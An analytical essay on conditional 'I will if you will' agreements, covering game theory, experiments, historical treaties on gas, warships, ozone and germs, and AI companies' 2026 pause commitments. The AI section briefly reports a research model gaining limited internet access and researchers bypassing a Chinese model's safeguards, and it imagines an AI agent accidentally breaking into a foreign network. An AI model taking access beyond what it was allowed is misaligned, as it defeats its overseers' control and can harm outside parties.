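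Comparing the texts avoids the circular wait, because whether they match doesn't depend on what the players go on to do. But the method is fragile, since two programs that would behave identically but differ by one comma would race each other. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a more flexible program, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They showed that two such programs do cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

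In 2010, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues generalised the idea in what they called a *commitment folk theorem*. If players can choose from a rich enough set of conditional commitments, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. In our prisoner's dilemma, either side can secure 42 by racing, so a deal that gives each side 80 is possible. A lopsided deal is also possible, in which a coin toss decides whether both sides hold back or only they do. We would then average 85 and they would average 58, which is still better for them than 42. The theorem doesn't determine which deal the sides will choose, and two governments that both want an agreement could fail to get one because each holds out for better terms.

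The players also have to see each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical even for AI systems. A government's closest equivalent to a readable program is probably a published law. Foreigners can read it, but they can't be sure officials will enforce it.

### What people do with conditional promises

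Many people are willing to cooperate if others do, even without a contract. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr gave 44 students in Zurich 20 tokens each and put them in groups of four. Each token a student paid into a common fund returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so paying one in cost the giver 0.6 tokens and earned the other three 1.2 between them. The students stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others.

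Half of the 44 participants gave more when the others gave more, while 13 gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another six gave more as the others' contributions rose to about half their tokens, then gave less as those contributions rose further. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined the results of 17 replications, covering more than 7,000 participants, and found much the same pattern.

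However, only four of the Zurich students matched the others' contributions exactly. Most of the conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others, which would make cooperation decay over repeated rounds. Suppose three people each give 80 per cent of the average the others in their group gave in the previous round, and a fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they give about 5 in the next round and 3 in the one after. Cooperation can therefore disappear even in a group where most people are conditional cooperators.

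A binding pledge can stop the decay. *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 96 students in Istanbul played almost the same game for ten rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, students could consent to an agreement that took effect only if all four members of their group consented. The agreement committed everyone to give all 20 points in half the groups and 10 points in the other half.

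A weak agreement isn't always easier to reach than a strong one. About 80 per cent of students consented at first to both the full and the half agreement. Over the ten rounds, 10 of the 12 groups with the full agreement reached it more than half the time, compared with 5 of the 12 groups with the half agreement. Members earned 32 points in a round when their group reached the full agreement and an average of 21.8 when it didn't. Some students refused the half agreement but voluntarily gave more than 10 points, probably to show they wanted a better deal.

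The experiment is encouraging, but the computer made cheating impossible. The students also all had the same stakes and could see exactly what cooperation was worth. Every group had the option of an agreement, so the experiment doesn't measure how much difference that option made.

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target. In *How to design climate negotiations*, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) argued that individual commitments and reviews would not overcome free-riding. They proposed a common commitment, preferably to a global carbon price, on the principle "I will if you will". Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft explain in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* that a common commitment assures each party that it has to contribute only if all the others must follow the same rule. With a single price, a country that asks the others to do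 more also raises its own obligation.

A conditional offer can persuade the public less than game theory would suggest. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries, in which only unconditional pledges raised public support abroad. A government may therefore do well to take one modest step unconditionally and make the expensive steps conditional.

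### Seven choices

Someone drafting or judging a conditional commitment can work through seven choices in order.

1. Members: whose refusal would ruin the agreement?
2. Threshold: how many of them must sign before it binds anyone?
3. Trigger: what event makes all the promises apply at once?
4. Limit: what exactly must the members not do, and can others see whether they do it?
5. Detection: how likely are the others to notice cheating while they can still respond?
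6. Response: what will they do about it, and will they want to do it when the time comes?
7. Exit: how can a member leave without gaining an advantage?

### Members and threshold

In 1969 most professional ice hockey players wore no helmet, though many thought it foolish not to. They believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and one said they would all wear helmets if the league required it. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used cases like this to study how many people have to change together. He let *k* be the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraint even if nobody else joins them.

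In the Zurich game, *k* is 3. If two people each give all 20 tokens, each gets back 16, which is less than they gave. If three do, each gets back 24. A fourth person who gives nothing ends up with 44, so the three may resent the arrangement even though they gain from it.

*k* can depend on how many people stay out. In Schelling's examples, a few ships can share the cost of a lighthouse and benefit from it, however many others use the light for free, but if enough crews hunt whales without limit, no group of crews can gain by holding back. An agreement on a dangerous technology is more like the whaling case if one outsider can cause the disaster or win the race. It must then include everyone who could do either, but can leave out those with no realistic chance of catching up.

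Requiring more signatures reduces free-riding but makes an agreement more likely to fail. If an agreement in the Zurich game binds its signers once three of the four people have signed, the fourth gets 32 by joining and 44 by staying out, so each person would rather let the other three sign. If the agreement requires all four, nobody can free-ride, because one refusal leaves everyone with 20. But a single stubborn or confused person can block it. If each person has an 80 per cent chance of consenting and they decide independently, all four will consent only 41 per cent of the time. With ten people, the figure is 11 per cent.

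Sometimes a smaller group can bring in the rest. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, study the smallest coalition that can tip everybody from a bad equilibrium to a good one. Such a coalition can exist in a stag hunt with several players but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where outsiders still gain by racing no matter how many others hold back.

A pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed is an *assurance contract*. Crowdfunding sites use the same principle when they refund people if a project misses its target. Signers don't risk paying for nothing, but a person who expects the project to fail has no reason to sign. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) proposed paying signers a bonus if too few people sign.

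In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur asks each of them to sign a contract and pay $80. If the other nine sign, the tenth gains $20 by signing too. If any of the nine doesn't, the tenth still gains by signing, because the entrepreneur refunds the $80 and adds a bonus of, say, $5. Laboratory experiments with such bonuses have worked, according to Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026).

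A bonus could also encourage signing in the table above, where, if the rival refuses, we get 42 whether or not we sign. A government embarrassed to have signed in vain might count that as a loss of 1 point, and a bonus worth 2 would make signing attractive again. But somebody has to pay for the bonus, and a party that never intends to hold back could sign just to collect it if it is sure that another will refuse. The forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* also argues that such contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to tell who values the result.

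### Trigger and limit

A fixed start date suits two or three parties that are already negotiating. A neutral body is more useful when nobody wants to go first. Schelling notes that proposing a bargain can make a party look eager, which weakens its position. If the body keeps each pledge secret until it has enough of them, a government can sign without showing its rivals how much it wants the agreement. Parallel national laws need no central body, but legislatures are slow, and the laws have to define the condition the same way.

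The limit has to be on something the other members can observe, even if that isn't what they care about. Schelling's example is a firm that pays its salespeople by their sales because it can't measure their effort. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless. The limit should also leave little room for judgement. If it is vague and somebody may have crossed it, both sides will be tempted to decide that nothing happened, because neither wants the consequences.

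In experiments on climate cooperation, success can depend heavily on knowing the exact threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes groups of ten who could contribute towards avoiding a catastrophe that would cost every member money. Groups were almost certain to succeed when they knew how much was needed, even if they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation broke down when they didn't know the amount.

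An uncertain threshold brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a catastrophe will cost each of ten people €15 unless together they contribute 150 chips at €1 each. If the others have given 149, the last chip saves its giver €15. Now suppose the number needed is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200. One more chip then lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the person who spends €1 on it, so everyone wants the others to give it.

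Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that groups succeed when uncertainty is below a certain level and fail when it is above it. In a related experiment, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a warning that located the threshold to within 10 per cent improved cooperation, though not reliably, while one that located it to within 30 per cent did not improve it.

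Nobody can say to within 10 per cent how capable an AI system must be before it is dangerous. Under an agreement to "stop before it becomes dangerous", each member could therefore hope that one more step is safe. Negotiators can instead set an exact limit, well below the level they think is dangerous, and make the whole agreement lapse if anyone crosses it. The limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but each member will know which step would end the agreement.

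### Detecting cheating in time

Suppose both sides have signed in the prisoner's dilemma. If we cheat and nobody notices, we get 90. If they catch us in time, they race too and we get 42. If *d* is the chance that they catch us in time, cheating gets us on average

90(1 − *d*) + 42*d* = 90 − 48*d*

We do better to keep the agreement, which is worth 80, when *d* is more than 10/48, or about 21 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation. The threshold is low because we gain 10 points if cheating succeeds and lose 38 if it fails.

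Late detection is less of a deterrent. Suppose the results build up evenly over the life of the agreement, and the others respond only after a fraction *f* of it has passed. A cheat who is caught then gets 42 + 48*f*, and the chance of catching it must exceed

10 / (48(1 − *f*))

| Share of the agreement's life that passes before the others respond | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
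| A quarter | 28% |
| Half | 42% |
| Three quarters | 83% |
| More than 79% | Even certain detection isn't enough |

Cheating may be harder to deter in a real race than this suggests, because a cheat could gain most of its advantage in one late breakthrough. The others would have to respond before then. Suppose a secret project needs six months to get a decisive lead and the others need two months to restart their own work. Inspectors then have four months to find the project. A 6 per cent chance of discovery each month would give them about a 22 per cent chance overall, just above the 21 per cent needed. If the others need five months to restart, inspectors have only one month, so the chance of discovery in that month must exceed 21 per cent.

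The required chance of detection also depends on the size of the prize. If winning alone without a disaster were worth 120 instead of 100, undetected cheating would yield 108 on average, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 42 per cent. But in the stag hunt, a side that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, even if nobody is watching. Inspections are still useful because they reassure each side that the other sees the danger as it does.

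Schelling adds that it matters whether people can observe individual choices or only the total. If ten fleets share a fishing ground and the stock falls faster than it should, everyone knows that somebody has cheated but not who. They can only punish everybody or nobody, so a fleet gains nothing by being honest.

### Response and exit

A threat to start racing again deters cheating only if the others would carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma they would, because racing in response raises their result from 36 to 42. In the version of the table that produces chicken, where a race between two sides has a 60 per cent risk of disaster, racing in response lowers their result from 36 to 28, so a cheat could reasonably expect them to tolerate the cheating. The members of such an agreement need a response that harms the cheat without restarting the race, such as trade penalties, and they should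 commit to it in advance.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) suggests collecting deposits along with the parties' commitments through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. If a cheat who is caught in time also loses a deposit worth *B* points, the chance of detection needs to exceed only 10/(48 + *B*). A deposit worth 52 points would lower this threshold from 21 per cent to 10. But detecting cheating is much harder to automate than seizing a deposit.

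Mistaken accusations make cheating more tempting because they reduce the value of being honest. If honest members face a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm that restarts the race, keeping the agreement is worth 76.2 instead of 80, and the chance of catching a real cheat must rise to about 29 per cent to deter cheating. Mistakes do less harm if members can reverse the first response, such as an urgent inspection or a short suspension.

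Schelling recommends dividing large promises into small ones. If two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars provided the other does, whoever gives second may cheat. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. Suppose we divide the agreement in the payoff table into ten equal stages and can check each one before starting the next. A party that cheats in the first stage gains 1 point, but then loses 34.2 points over the remaining nine if the race resumes. The last stage is the weak point because a cheat has no later stages to lose, so an agreement with no fixed end is safer. Small stages also don't help if cheating in a single stage is enough to win the race.

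Members will want a way out in case they were wrong about the danger or an outsider catches up. Under Heitzig's rule, a country in a recession could lower its pledge, and everyone else's obligations would adjust automatically if the pledges were gradual. That makes joining less frightening. But members can rely less on promises that are easy to change, and if the pledges are all-or-nothing, one reduction can release everybody.

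An open exit is less dangerous than secret cheating, because the others can start racing at the same time. The leaver then gets 42 instead of 80, and will normally want to leave only if its view of the stakes has changed. But a member could prepare in secret and announce its exit only when it is ready to race. If the others need four months to restart, one month's notice would give that member a three-month head start. The notice period should therefore be longer than the others need to restart, and inspections should continue until it ends.

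## What past conditional agreements show

Governments made conditional promises about dangerous technologies long before game theorists analyzed them, and the outcomes of several are now known. Agreements on poison gas, battleship guns and ozone-destroying chemicals all depended in some way on what other countries did. A pause in genetic research and a ban on biological weapons did not, so they are useful comparisons.

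### A gas ban with loopholes

In the Hague Declaration of 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in wars between members, and it lapsed if a non-member joined the war (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). A member could leave by giving a year's notice.

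On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from more than 5,700 cylinders along a front of about six kilometres. The main enemies had all accepted the declaration, and the United States, which never did, was still neutral, so the condition about non-members doesn't explain why the declaration failed.

The limit was badly drafted, however, because it covered only projectiles, and chlorine drifting out of a cylinder is not one. German lawyers later argued that even gas shells were allowed if they also scattered fragments, as the legal historian Miloš Vec (2017) describes in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*. Another Hague rule banned all poison, but pre-war legal writers had mostly applied it to poisoned wells and food. Fritz Haber, the chemist who organised the German gas programme, said after the war that the head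 of the General Staff had personally checked the law and was convinced that it permitted gas. German officials also called the attack a reprisal for earlier French use of gas. Modern scholars reject that excuse, and Germany would not have needed it if the attack had clearly been legal.

The violation was obvious, but the response was slow. Britain did not use gas until September, five months later. Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry, so its generals could expect to stay ahead for a while. Its enemies were already at war with it and had few other penalties to threaten. Even protests were rare. Vec found that British leaders denounced the attack, but found no official protest from France or the neutral United States. By the end of the war, gas had killed more than 100,000 people, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

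The declaration may not have done much to restrain the use of gas in the eight months before Ypres either. The great powers all had small stocks of chemical weapons in 1914, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013) points out that gas had serious military drawbacks as well as legal ones.

### A promise not to use gas first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war but not their manufacture, partly because ordinary chemical factories can make poison gas. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) quotes a French delegate who warned in 1920 that the manufacture of gas would be even harder to prevent than that of guns. A ban on use needed no inspectors, because the victims of an attack would know that gas had been used.

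The Protocol's members agreed "to be bound as between themselves", which Zanders interprets as a contract that stops applying once one side breaks it. Many governments made this explicit in reservations, conditions a country adds when it joins. France, for example, would no longer be bound towards an enemy if that enemy or its allies used gas. The Protocol thus became a promise not to use gas first, backed by the threat of retaliation with gas.

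The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify (formally accept) it until 1975. According to NTI, ratification originally failed because of lobbying by the chemical industry and the army's Chemical Warfare Service. President Franklin Roosevelt nevertheless announced in 1943 that the country would use gas only if its enemies used it first.

Italy broke the 1925 Geneva Protocol by using gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to it. Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. In Europe, where both sides had large stocks, armies hardly used gas in battle during the Second World War, though the Nazis murdered enormous numbers of people with it in extermination camps.

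Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, report that historians generally give three reasons for this restraint in battle: both sides threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not prepared to use it. The evidence from Germany supports more than one of these reasons. Legro (2000) says many of Germany's newest agents were not in deliverable form when the war began, and that early victories and a shortage of raw materials then made gas a lower priority. But he also thinks fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced the German armed forces.

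Some of that fear may have rested on a mistake. Germany had developed nerve gases, which were far deadlier than any gas the Allies had. Some German experts suspected that the Allies had nerve gases too, but the historian Ulf Schmidt notes that Allied intelligence knew almost nothing about them until the war was over.

*Holding Their Breath*, a EuropeNow review of a book about Allied gas policy, probably goes too far in concluding that only enemy use would ever have triggered Allied use. In July 1944 Winston Churchill seems to have been eager to start using gas, and he gave up the idea, unconvinced, when his military chiefs advised against it. Schmidt suspects the chiefs may have exaggerated how ready they were while arguing against an attack they did not want to make.

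Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation does not fully explain the restraint. American forces did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels on Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and, in their view, there was no threat of gas in return. They think governments dreaded gas more than firebombing because decades of treaties and public disgust had made gas seem unlike other weapons and had kept armies from adopting it as standard equipment. This is plausible, but the use of gas in Ethiopia and China shows that disgust often gave little protection to people who couldn't retaliate.

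### A limit that rose if others refused it

The 1936 London Naval Treaty contains an unusually clear conditional clause, which naval historians call the escalator clause. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limits the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, but raises the limit to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty fails to agree to the lower limit by 1 April 1937.

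Two of the five Washington powers, Japan and Italy, had not signed the new treaty when the American negotiator Norman Davis (1936) described it to the Senate. Davis also regretted that it did not limit each navy's total tonnage. Countries that could not build larger ships could still build more of them.

Japan refused the 14-inch limit, so the limit rose to 16 inches. By then Britain had already started two battleships with 14-inch guns, according to the Navy General Board, a naval history site. Heavy guns took so long to make that Britain had to choose a size before it knew whether Japan would agree. The United States had also planned 14-inch guns for its next two battleships, but it had not begun building them and switched to 16-inch guns. Both countries had signed the same clause, but it protected the United States much better because its ships were started later.

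The treaty also let a member exceed the limits if a non-member built ships over them, but only as far as the member's security required, and normally after notifying the other members and consulting them for three months. Members had to send each other the details of a new ship at least four months before laying its keel. In 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships over the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. Britain, France and the United States raised the limit to 45,000 tons without waiting for proof. Japan was secretly building the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and weighed well over 60,000 tons.

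The escalator clause protected its signatories, as a conditional promise can, by releasing them from their commitments when a rival stayed out. But Japan lost nothing by staying out, so the clause gave it no reason to join.

### Making it expensive to stay out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO) as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years longer. Members had to report their production and trade every year, and could not attach reservations to the treaty.

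The Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven members had ratified it and together accounted for "at least two-thirds of 1986 estimated global consumption". Any group of countries with more than a third of consumption could therefore block it by waiting. Seven western European countries and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, all ratified on 16 December 1988, so none had to ratify before the others. By the start date, 29 countries and the Community had ratified.

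The Protocol also required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year, and later to ban products that contained them. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it kept to the same limits, so the penalty was for exceeding the limits rather than for not signing.

An example with invented numbers shows how the threshold and the trade bans work together. Suppose a country saves 5 by staying out, while losing all its trade in these goods would cost it 12. If members account for a quarter of that trade, staying out costs 3 and is still worthwhile. If they account for two-thirds, it costs 8, and the country is better off joining.

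Trade bans alone did not bring in every country. China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to help pay for the change. Every country in the United Nations eventually ratified, so members rarely had to use the bans, and their effect is hard to measure.

The cuts went much further than the original targets. Members could tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote if the majority accounted for at least half of all members' consumption, and the new limits bound even those who voted against them. Within a few years, richer members had agreed to end almost all CFC production by 1996. The world has now phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

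There was also some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Air measurements later showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell again soon after the scientists published their findings.

Montreal was an easier case than most arms races, however. US government analysts in the 1980s estimated that cutting CFCs would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country did the same, which would have justified acting alone. Companies could also develop replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market, and the Protocol helped create one.

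### A pause among scientists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that this might create a new disease. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have used DNA from viruses, including some that cause cancer in animals.

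The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most of the work resume, with safety measures that matched the risk. They kept a few experiments off limits. As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the pause, although it had no treaty, inspectors or fixed penalties.

Biologists would have gained little by breaking the pause. They mainly wanted credit for discoveries, which they could get only by publishing, and publishing would have exposed the violation. Only a few laboratories had mastered the techniques, and several of their leading scientists had signed the letter. Anyone who ignored it might also have lost grants and the respect of colleagues. Biologists also knew that a meeting would soon review the decision, and they had plenty of other research to do in the meantime.

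The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments might have been harder to keep a few years later, when companies began using these techniques to make drugs and could profit from work they kept secret. The danger also turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and James Watson, who signed the letter calling for the pause, came to regret it. The pause shows that rivals can stop briefly when they have little to gain by continuing, but it doesn't show that they would stop for years if large profits or the outcome of a war depended on the work.

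### A ban without inspection

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Zanders points out that, unlike the Geneva Protocol, the convention did not release a member from its promise when another member broke theirs.

Nixon gave up less than it might seem when he renounced biological weapons. They were unpredictable, and the United States could threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. It also had an interest in discouraging poorer states from developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Renouncing the weapons was probably the better choice for the United States even if the Soviet Union did not do the same.

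Around the time they joined the Convention, Soviet leaders secretly expanded their biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories with a civilian cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its own programme. An American offer of inspections might not have changed Soviet policy, but without inspections the Americans had no good way to prove that they had stopped.

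The limit was also hard to check. The Convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, and a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Other members had no right to visit the plant, and if they had complained to the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action. A senior scientist defected and described the programme in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, almost twenty years after the expansion began.

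### Why some of them held

| Agreement | What could a cheat gain? | Could others see it? | Was there a substitute? | Did outsiders lose by staying out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration | Perhaps a breakthrough in a deadlocked war | Yes, at once | Nothing else had broken the deadlock | No |
| Geneva Protocol | Little against an enemy that had gas, more against one that didn't | Yes, at once | Explosives and firebombs | No |
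| London Naval Treaty | Larger ships and guns | Only partly | More ships within the limits | No |
| Montreal Protocol | Modest profits | Yes, in the air and in trade figures | Yes, within a few years | Yes, they lost trade |
| DNA pause | A lead of a few months | Yes, on publication | Other experiments | Probably, in grants and reputation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A secret weapon | Rarely | Nuclear weapons | No |

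The two gas agreements make the best comparison because they covered the same weapon and largely the same countries. A violation was equally easy to see in 1915 and 1940, but in 1915 Germany had a lead and its enemies needed months to respond, while in 1940 both sides had gas and masks ready. This fits the theory that cheating is worthwhile when its benefits arrive before the response. Other differences could also explain the outcome, since memories of the first war had made people hate gas, and armies in the second war usually moved too fast for gas to be as useful.

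The value of cheating seems to have mattered most. It was low in the DNA pause and fell steadily under the Montreal Protocol as replacements improved. Substitutes help mainly by lowering this value, so they are not really a separate cause. A substitute also has to satisfy the country tempted to cheat. Nixon thought nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary, but the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons, still wanted germ weapons.

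Of the four conditional agreements, the Montreal Protocol is the only one that clearly achieved its purpose, and the only one with a formal penalty for outsiders, a trade ban. But a similar ban might not have changed Japan's decision in 1936. Its leaders considered naval strength essential to the country's survival, and they later went to war partly because of an American oil embargo. Penalties work best when an outsider would lose more in trade than it gains by staying out.

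### How far six cases can support a rule

Six cases are too few to establish a general rule. Even if each of the four features in the table is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and these agreements can cover at most six of them. The features also tend to occur together. Under Montreal, violations were visible, substitutes were available and outsiders faced penalties, so we can't tell from its success which of these was necessary.

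These are also famous cases, not a random sample. Governments may find it easiest to ban things they don't much want, which would make agreements look more powerful than they are. On the other hand, an agreement that prevents a race attracts less attention than one broken by a gas attack, which would make agreements look weaker than they are. Because we know the results, we may also assume that cheating was valuable wherever somebody cheated. A fairer test would take every agreement of a certain kind, such as all arms treaties since 1899, and have people rate the value of cheating from documents written before the outcome was known.

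The cases are more useful against sweeping claims, since one clear exception refutes a claim about every agreement. The DNA pause refutes the claim that competitors never hold back without a treaty. The gas attack at Ypres refutes the claim that members will always keep a promise if everyone would see them break it. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a country can sign a ban and secretly violate it for nearly two decades, even when its main rival has already stopped.

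## Conditional commitments on AI and how compliance could be checked

Since at least 2018, AI companies have been promising to slow down or stop under certain conditions. Some promises are specific, but by early December 2026 no frontier developer had bound itself to hold back if named rivals did the same.

### Promises made before the summer of 2026

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

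A promise like this could end a race without requiring anything from the rival. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the rival is close enough and has the right values. Founders started several of these companies because they distrusted the existing ones, so they are unlikely to judge a competitor so favorably. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. That statement doesn't specify what would start such a period or repeat the promise to stop competing.

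OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 contains a condition that works in the opposite direction, allowing OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Like the escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty, the condition saves a careful party from being the only one bound. But the naval clause came with a common limit that would have held if everyone had accepted it, while OpenAI's clause offers rivals nothing for being careful. OpenAI's clause also fits badly with Altman's more recent view that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, as reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for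 industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, made the widest promise of this period. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This commitment to stop includes a Chinese developer, but each company sets its own level and nobody enforces it. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later released GLM-5.3, the model whose safeguards Anthropic's researchers bypassed with simple techniques.

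In 2023, Anthropic went further than most by promising not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready. It removed that promise in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

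The "others will" argument is a reasonable objection to an unconditional promise to pause, because a side that holds back alone gets 36 instead of 42 in the payoff table. But the argument supports making the promise conditional instead of removing it. Anthropic could have named the companies that mattered and offered to pause if they signed too. The condition it chose depends on how it judges its own position, so rivals can't tell when the condition is met or do anything to meet it.

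### From the July statement to the November proposals

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a request to the US government and places no limits on anyone. Its signatories include Kaplan, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge has some value in a stag hunt, where two rivals may race only because each thinks the other is less worried. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

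OpenAI then paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

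Rivals showed little sign of slowing down in response to OpenAI's pauses. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October, less than two weeks after the second pause ended. Release dates are weak evidence, however, because companies finish most of a model's training well before releasing it. Anthropic did announce a delay two months later, but gave other reasons for it. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for about two weeks and recover. OpenAI paused because of its own security failures, so the pauses didn't depend on what other companies did and gave rivals no particular reason to join in.

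Amodei's September plan has three steps: outside evaluators in each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. Among the other chief executives, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis supported the direction but said the details needed work, according to Berkowitz. Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators, which was the only promise in these replies that outsiders could later check.

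Governments acted soon afterwards. On 29 September the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement with six AI companies. Altman describes it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. Also in September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would make an agreement safer, though it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, US officials could explain the accident before China treated the intrusion as an attack or as proof of cheating on the agreement.

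On 30 November OpenAI and Amodei each published a proposal. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

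Amodei wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing more generally. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The law would also block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

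Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for catching misuse, and was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models.

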